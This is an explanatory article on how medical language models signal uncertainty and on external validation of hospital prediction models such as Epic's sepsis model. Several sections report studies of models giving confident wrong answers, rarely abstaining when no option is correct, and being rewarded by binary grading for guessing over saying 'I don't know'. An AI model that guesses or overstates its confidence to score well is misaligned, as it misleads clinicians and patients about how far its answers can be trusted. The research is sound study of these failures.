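Suppose a doctor describes a 58-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain ten days after a hip replacement, and asks a model for the most likely cause. The doctor repeats the question ten times:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 4 | clot in the lung |
| PE | 2 | clot in the lung |
| A blood clot in the lung | 1 | clot in the lung |
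| Pneumonia | 2 | pneumonia |
| Heart attack | 1 | heart attack |

The simplest signal is stated confidence. A doctor asks how sure the model is, and it outputs "95%". The model generates this number token by token, like the rest of its text, so the number may not match its internal probabilities.

Token probability comes directly from the model's calculations. If the doctor offers four options and pulmonary embolism is option A, the software can record the probability of the token "A" when the model answers, perhaps 0.72. This takes one run, but the company that operates the model has to make the probabilities available.

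Agreement needs only the answers. Seven of the ten have the same meaning, so the agreement is 70%.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings are spread. As Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, describe it, software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group then goes into the usual formula for entropy:

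−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits

Treating the five wordings as five different answers would give an entropy of 2.12 bits, but almost half of that comes from phrasing alone. Semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and 3.32 bits if each means something different.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the first two signals on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. They asked nine models for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability each model gave to its letter. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date.

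Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100, although accuracy ranged from 57% to 89%. GPT-3.5 gave a confidence of at least 98 for 91% of its wrong answers. Token probabilities were also too high on the whole, but they were better at separating right answers from wrong ones in all nine models. The AUROC for this task ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability and from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, did best with both signals:

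| GPT-4o | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for telling right from wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy above the best cut-off | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy below the best cut-off | 79% | 66% |
| Share of wrong answers above the cut-off | 26% | 13% |

Token probability had a better Brier score than stated confidence in every model, but for GPT-4o the difference was tiny. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so assigning a confidence of 89% to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10. By this measure, GPT-4o's stated confidence was no more useful than a constant.

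Token probability could be used in practice by having GPT-4o answer only when the probability is above the cut-off. It would then answer about 72% of the questions, with an error rate of about 2%, and the rule would miss one in eight of the model's wrong answers. The rule would probably do slightly worse on new questions, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same questions they tested it on.

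Many users cannot apply this rule because they lack access to token probabilities. The study had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their developers did not provide these probabilities at the time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose another problem, because even unsound reasoning may make the answer letter almost certain by the time the model reaches it.

### Calibration of newer models

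Stated confidence has improved since then, at least on ordinary exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (June 2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

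| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2% |

GPT-5's calibration error was half that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

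Averaged over the models, the calibration error ranged from 4.1% for questions about skin to 14.1% for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) also found that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the specialty and the type of question. But some of the measured error in each specialty is due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 100 answers with 90% confidence, its measured calibration error would still average about 2.4 percentage points. The 4.1% for skin is therefore close to what good calibration would produce, but the 14.1% for social and preventive medicine is well above it.

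A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 10%, but it is underconfident. A 10% calibration error therefore does not imply confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues suggest.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) also compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, and it does report how often they were confidently wrong. The study gave five models 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time with an average confidence of 91%, and GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%. GPT-4o answered 18% of all questions wrongly with at least 80% confidence, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, was right half the time with an average confidence of 99%.

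Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the questions, for example that clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely fell, which they interpret as a failure to account for uncertainty. But the warnings did not remove any details, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, so a calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same.

Models that answer questions about medical images are still overconfident. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about scans and X-rays, and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers to the same question. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Neither using a larger model nor asking for step-by-step reasoning reliably improved calibration.

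Recalibration with Platt scaling helped much more, reducing the expected calibration error of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 24% to 4% for closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and from 42% to 4% for open ones. When answers were grouped by confidence into groups of equal size instead of equal width, the remaining error was about 10%, so the 4% partly reflects the grouping method. Platt scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so Byun and colleagues added a score for whether the answer was grounded in the image, which raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

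### Questions without a correct option

Several groups have removed the correct option from multiple-choice exam questions to see whether models reject the remaining options.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of questions. The hardest set came from clinical challenges in the journal *JAMA*, which present a real, complicated case and ask what to do next. They replaced the correct option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and kept the three wrong options. Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time.

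GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" in about half of the *JAMA* cases, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. When "I don't know" was offered instead, GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25% of cases, and when "I need assistance" was offered instead, it chose that in 20%. When the list contained both "None of the above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. On average, the 17 models chose a wrong treatment or test in 71% of the *JAMA* cases and "I don't know" in 5%.

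Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary questions and its rate of rejecting wrong options the "humility deficit", and report that it grows with model size. Part of that growth follows from how the deficit is calculated. A tiny model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time on both tasks, so it has no deficit. As models improve at ordinary questions, the deficit grows unless they improve just as fast at rejecting wrong options. More worryingly, some large open models rejected wrong options less often than random guessing would.

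*When Confidence Fails* includes a similar test, in which the replacement option was "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Here the newer model appears to do worse:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "insufficient information" | 38% | 19% |
| Average stated confidence | 86% | 69% |
| Wrong with a confidence of at least 80% | 43% | 19% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o, but usually with lower confidence. If a hospital had ignored answers below 80% confidence, GPT-5 would have misled it less than half as often as GPT-4o. The replacement option is also debatable, because the question still contained all its clinical details and a doctor who knew the missing answer would say that none of the options was right. That may be why GPT-5.2 did better when the replacement was "None of the above".

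In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by hiding the question. The models saw a list of options and the choice "I abstain", which the instructions described as a safety-critical decision. They still rarely abstained. They had no clinical information on which to base an answer, so this is better evidence that they tend to answer regardless.

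Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that giving models an explicit option to abstain led to safer behaviour, while using larger models brought little improvement. In CLEAR, adding "I don't know" to a list of answers that already contained "None of the above" had inconsistent effects. GPT-5.2 chose wrong options 3 percentage points more often on the *JAMA* cases and 2 points less often on the American exam questions. Developers therefore have to test the exact wording they plan to use.

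### Asking for more information

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models from 2026 give a diagnosis, ask for one more item of information or pass the case to a clinician. The models were GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. Yang and Wu used 50 synthetic patients and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's recorded symptoms and history, without telling the models how much was hidden.

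These models did hold back, but in different ways. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases when it had three quarters of the evidence. Qwen asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of it, and in 50% when it had all of it.

Asking for an item did not clearly make Qwen's diagnoses more accurate. When Qwen received an item it had chosen, it gave a diagnosis 68% of the time, and 65% of those diagnoses were right. When the item was picked at random, it gave a diagnosis 57% of the time, and 67% of those were right. The difference in how often it gave a diagnosis could be due to chance.

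The experiment cannot show which model behaved best, because the patient records do not specify when a doctor should have taken over. Yang and Wu also switched off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models at their default settings. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Up to the 2025 models, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed on ordinary exam questions, but results were mixed on questions with no correct option.

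### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement and semantic entropy detect errors only when a model's answers vary. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis 98% of the time, there is an 82% chance that ten sampled answers will all contain it. When they do, agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, the same as when a model gives the correct answer every time. Sampling more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that diagnosis, but does not show that it is wrong.

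Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to provoke such mistakes. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but says the patient was born without a brain. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 52% of the time, compared with 66% for five physicians. Agreement between runs overstated the accuracy of all the leading models. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

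Phillips and colleagues found the same weakness on questions not designed to mislead. For the small model Qwen3 4B, many right and many wrong answers to general-knowledge questions had a semantic entropy of zero. They added a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. Combining the probe with semantic entropy generally improved error detection, but on open-ended medical questions it did not reliably help the system meet a chosen error rate. The probe also needs labelled answers for training.

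*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) measured how often unanimous answers are wrong in a system that samples eight answers from one model and relies on their agreement. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts and samples again with what it finds, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, 746 questions from the American medical licensing exam (59% of the test) had a unanimous answer in the first round, and 100 of these answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

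The researchers looked for signs of error when all eight answers were the same letter. They first checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, since answers that share a misconception may come with different justifications. They then searched for evidence against the unanimous answer, showed it to the model and asked the question again. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones, so most of the unanimous wrong answers did not change.

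Together, the two checks separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.69. Agreement alone cannot do better than 0.5 because it is the same for every unanimous answer. Adding the probability of the generated text raised the AUROC to 0.73.

Wang and colleagues then used "learn then test", one of the stricter methods related to conformal prediction, to choose when the system should abstain. With the error rate limited to 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Answering every unanimous question would also have met the limit in this sample, with an error rate of 13.4%. The method excluded that option because calibration used only about 373 questions, and around 50 errors in 373 answers is too close to 15% to rule out a true rate above the limit.

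With 875 more unanimous questions for calibration, the system could answer 89% of the unanimous questions under the same limit. Under a 10% limit, it could answer only 22%, with an observed error rate of 6.5%. These guarantees apply to new questions like those used for calibration. When the researchers combined two question sets for calibration, the method could not certify any answers. They tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

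### Why grading can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute confident errors partly to how developers train and grade models. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text.

A model that generates only true statements must, in effect, be able to distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. Suppose someone uses the model as a classifier, calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the test contains equal numbers of valid and false statements, then

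error rate when generating ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones, so V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model cannot tell true statements from false ones about people it has never read about. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. In medicine, this could apply to an arbitrary detail that appears in only one case report.

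Errors are not inevitable in the finished product despite the bound, because a developer can train the model to say "I don't know". But most tests, including nine of the ten popular ones that the paper examines, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, even "I don't know". An answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" however small p is.

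The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is right, exceeds the confidence threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90%. Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold has the same form if the benefit of a right answer is set to 1 and the harm of a wrong one to the penalty.

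Suppose two models both know the answers to 80 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 20:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Always guesses | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85 | 40 |

A developer who wants to top a ranking would choose the second model under the usual scoring and the first under the new one.

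This explains why a model would answer, but not why it would claim to be 95% sure. The usual tests ignore stated confidence, so they do not reward exaggerating it. GPT-5 showed this difference when no option was correct, usually choosing an answer but often with lower confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and adds another incentive. During later training, developers reward models for answers that people prefer, and people often prefer confident, fluent answers to cautious ones. If so, changing the tests alone would not fully solve the problem.

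A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. If the threshold for answering were 90%, it would answer and lose an average of 2 points per question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that penalties based on real harm would be impractical because harm depends on the use and the user. They support their case with mathematics and a survey of tests, but they did not train models under different grading rules and compare the errors.

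### From exam questions to consultations

Exam questions state the relevant findings clearly, and the correct answer is normally one of the options. Patients leave things out, use their own words and may mention the decisive symptom only when asked. Even small changes to exam questions can affect a model's performance. Guo and colleagues cite one experiment in which paraphrasing questions lowered the scores of 34 models, and another in which replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" reduced accuracy by up to 38%.

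Exam questions also describe an unusual mix of patients. Positive predictive value falls as a disease becomes rarer, so a stated confidence of 95% can be calibrated on exam cases, where the disease is common, but far too high in general practice.

Exam marks usually count every mistake equally, although missing a heart attack is far worse than misnaming a harmless rash. Exam questions also do not test whether a model is calibrated on the detailed advice a patient might receive about doses, side effects and when to seek urgent care. To measure calibration in real use, researchers would need a random sample of consultations, the model's confidence in each piece of advice, and clinicians' later judgement of whether that advice was right.

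## Testing models on patients from other hospitals

Benchmarks that use real patients often take their test patients from the same hospitals as their training patients, so they measure the model's error only at those hospitals. External validation means testing the finished model on patients with known diagnoses from a place or time that was not used to build it.

### Why results differ between hospitals

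Even within one hospital system, the result depends on which patients are in the test. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 overall. Among emergency department patients, it was 0.92 for those who went home and 0.75 for those who were admitted. Someone with a sprained ankle is easy to distinguish from a patient with sepsis, but admitted patients without sepsis are often seriously ill for other reasons.

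The AUROC also depends on how sepsis is defined. The 0.89 is for Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, under which 2.9% of the visits counted as sepsis. The same predictions had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition used for American hospitals' quality reports, which 1.2% of visits met, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance, which 2.0% met.

Hospitals also record the same information differently. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer risk model developed from a screening trial. The trial asked every participant about family history, while clinic notes tend to mention only relatives with aggressive cancer. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in clinic notes than it did in the trial. By the time researchers tested the model on other patients, urologists were also taking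 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, and pathologists had changed how they graded tumours. The model underestimated these patients' risk.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Differences between hospitals can also mislead a model during training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each network on new patients from these hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia:

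| Training hospitals | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Both groups combined | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined patients, but no more than 0.805 within either hospital. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so knowing which hospital an image came from was almost enough to rank patients well.

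A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image shows how much knowing the hospital helps. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, the rule ranks them correctly 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the time. In 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and each of these ties counts as half, so the AUROC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

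Networks can easily learn where an image comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether networks use this information to predict pneumonia, the researchers built training sets that differed only in the share of each hospital's images that showed pneumonia. When the share was 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the hospitals' combined patients and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the combined patients and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

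The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the main experiment is probably mostly due to the 0.931 being inflated, though people often take it to mean that the network worked worse on Indiana's patients. Its 0.815 on Indiana's X-rays is about as good as its results within Mount Sinai and better than those within the NIH. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

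Training a model at the hospital that will use it does not rule out shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass external validation. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network that detects the tube instead of the collapse could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.

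### How often performance falls

A review of models from one company gives some idea of how often performance falls outside the developer's own tests. Epic Systems sells electronic health records to American hospitals, along with models that run inside them. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found 22 external validations of these models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. For five models, they could pool the AUROCs from several studies:

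| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled external AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Patel and colleagues judged that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell short of the range Epic reported. The model for missed appointments also did worse, but Epic gave no range for it. Some of these gaps reflect which patients the studies included. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third, on 215,731 people aged 65 or older, found 0.82. Because every model in the review came from Epic, the results cannot show how often medical models in general fall short.

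An average across hospitals also poorly predicts how a model will perform at the next hospital. The pooled AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis has a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but that interval describes only the average. The 11 individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and five were outside the interval. With a standard deviation of about 0.063, the usual formula for predicting one further result gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.79. A hospital that knew only the published results could therefore expect performance anywhere from the level of guessing to the lower part of Epic's reported range.

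A broader review, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* by Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), is similarly cautious about pooled figures because results vary with the dataset, the care setting and how far ahead a model predicts.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs from a patient's record and converts the total into a risk. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and Epic recommended alerting clinicians at a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic built the model with data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

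Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, independently tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged the other 843, so its positive predictive value was 843/6,971, or 12%. Only 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics.

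Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Both figures could therefore be correct, each for a different definition of sepsis.

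A later study of nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had sepsis in about 12% of stays, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. A likely reason is that hospitals with many very ill patients have more people without sepsis who look as if they have it. Higher prevalence alone does not lower the AUROC, which is based on comparing pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without.

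### Inputs that reveal what doctors suspect

Version 1 also had a leakage problem, meaning that its inputs included information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction is needed. One input was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an antibiotic order can raise the score when a doctor already suspects sepsis. The resulting alert may be correct, but it comes too late to help.

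Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan. They took the highest score in each stay up to three different points in time:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
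| Also before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and measurements of lactate, a substance that rises in severe illness. In 85% of stays with sepsis, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. Before any of these signs appeared, the model ranked patients no better than guessing would.

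Leakage is not the only explanation for the drop, because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of Epic's drop might have occurred without leakage. Epic's model gave Michigan's doctors no useful early warning.

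An ordinary external validation can miss leakage, because doctors at other hospitals also order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. To find it, someone has to check when each input enters the record. In a thyroid cancer study described below, the researchers excluded every variable that became available only after the prediction.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

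Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. All four had retrained it on their own data first. Because a fixed threshold would have meant something different in each system, the researchers chose the score that gave 60% sensitivity:

| Health system | Sepsis | AUROC | Score for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
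|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

These AUROCs match or exceed most of Epic's own figures, so external results are not always worse. Version 2 outperformed version 1 on the same patients in every system. But version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on these patients, so the new version does not explain all of the rise from Michigan's 0.63 in 2021 to 0.92 at MetroHealth. The new study also used the Sepsis-3 definition and included emergency patients who went home.

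AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was highest at MetroHealth, but four in five of the patients flagged there did not have sepsis, partly because sepsis was rare at that hospital. The threshold also does not transfer between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of cases, and would have detected fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a usable score existed. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there to 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%.

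Alerts can also influence the diagnosis used to judge them. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. All four systems showed the alerts to clinicians during the study. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, which suggests this effect was small, although version 1 alerts could already have had a similar effect.

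At Mass General Brigham, version 2 computed scores without showing them to anyone. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding scores from after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUROC. Version 2 seems able to identify some patients before doctors act, unlike version 1 at Michigan, although the two studies used different patients and definitions.

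An alert that comes before the Sepsis-3 onset time may still come later than a doctor would want to start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the median correct alert came only 1.9 hours before onset, but this was still 1.4 hours before the first order that suggested clinical suspicion. Clinicians in practice may therefore act later than clinicians reading a case description.

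Another sepsis model also did well at other hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

### One score per stay or one per hour

A sepsis model may produce hundreds of scores during one hospital stay, so researchers have to decide what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much this choice matters. They used 31,951 stays in the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where version 2 of the model ran silently and without local retraining.

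The researchers first gave each hospital stay a single score. For patients with sepsis, it was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%.

The positive predictive value follows from these figures and the prevalence. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the 31,951 stays, or 3.3%:

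PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| | Stays | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 1,049 | 62% | 650 |
| Without sepsis | 30,902 | 12.4% | 3,832 |
| Total | 31,951 | | 4,482 |

Of the 4,482 alarms, 650 were correct, which is 14.5%. There were about six false alarms for every correct one.

This formula can mislead when applied to a different group of patients. Sepsis was about twice as common among patients over 69, at 7.0%, and sensitivity was slightly higher, at 67%. If specificity had stayed at 87.6%, the positive predictive value would have been 29%. But specificity was only 68% in this group, so the actual positive predictive value was 13.7%. A hospital with many elderly patients therefore cannot predict its false alarms from its own prevalence and another hospital's specificity.

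Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the model hour by hour. For every hour from the second onward, they took each patient's highest score in the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The hourly AUROCs averaged 0.62, with more weight given to hours with more patients. The positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every correct one.

An invented example shows how the same scores can give such different results. In the eight hours before sepsis begins, one patient has scores of 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 35 and 40. Another patient, who never develops sepsis, has a score of 20 every hour. With one score per stay, the comparison is 40 against 20, so the AUROC is 1. With one score per hour, the first patient scores higher in only four of the eight hours, so the AUROC is 0.5.

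The two methods also weight patients differently. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours. When each stay counts once, a four-hour stay counts as much as a three-day stay. When counting by the hour, the three-day stay counts about 70 times and the four-hour stay two or three times. The hourly result therefore depends much more on whether the model can tell apart patients who are ill enough to stay.

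Other studies have found smaller gaps. In the four health systems, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.07 when Wong, Currey and colleagues scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. At Mass General Brigham, it fell from 0.89 to 0.84 with an eight-hour limit. Both studies used locally trained models. The averaging at Tufts may also matter, because an AUROC for a single hour compares only patients at the same point in their stay. If researchers instead pool all the hours, giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, also raises a model's AUROC.

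The right method depends on how clinicians use the score. If it only determines whether a patient goes on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, one score per stay is reasonable. If a nurse has to respond to each alert, the hourly results are closer to what the nurse will experience. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

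### Recalibration on local patients

A model can rank patients at a new hospital as well as it did at the original one and still predict their risks incorrectly. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, built a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. The AUROC was 0.896 on test patients from the original hospital and 0.892 on 122 patients from another. At the second hospital, the predicted risks added up to about 29 cases, but only 18 occurred.

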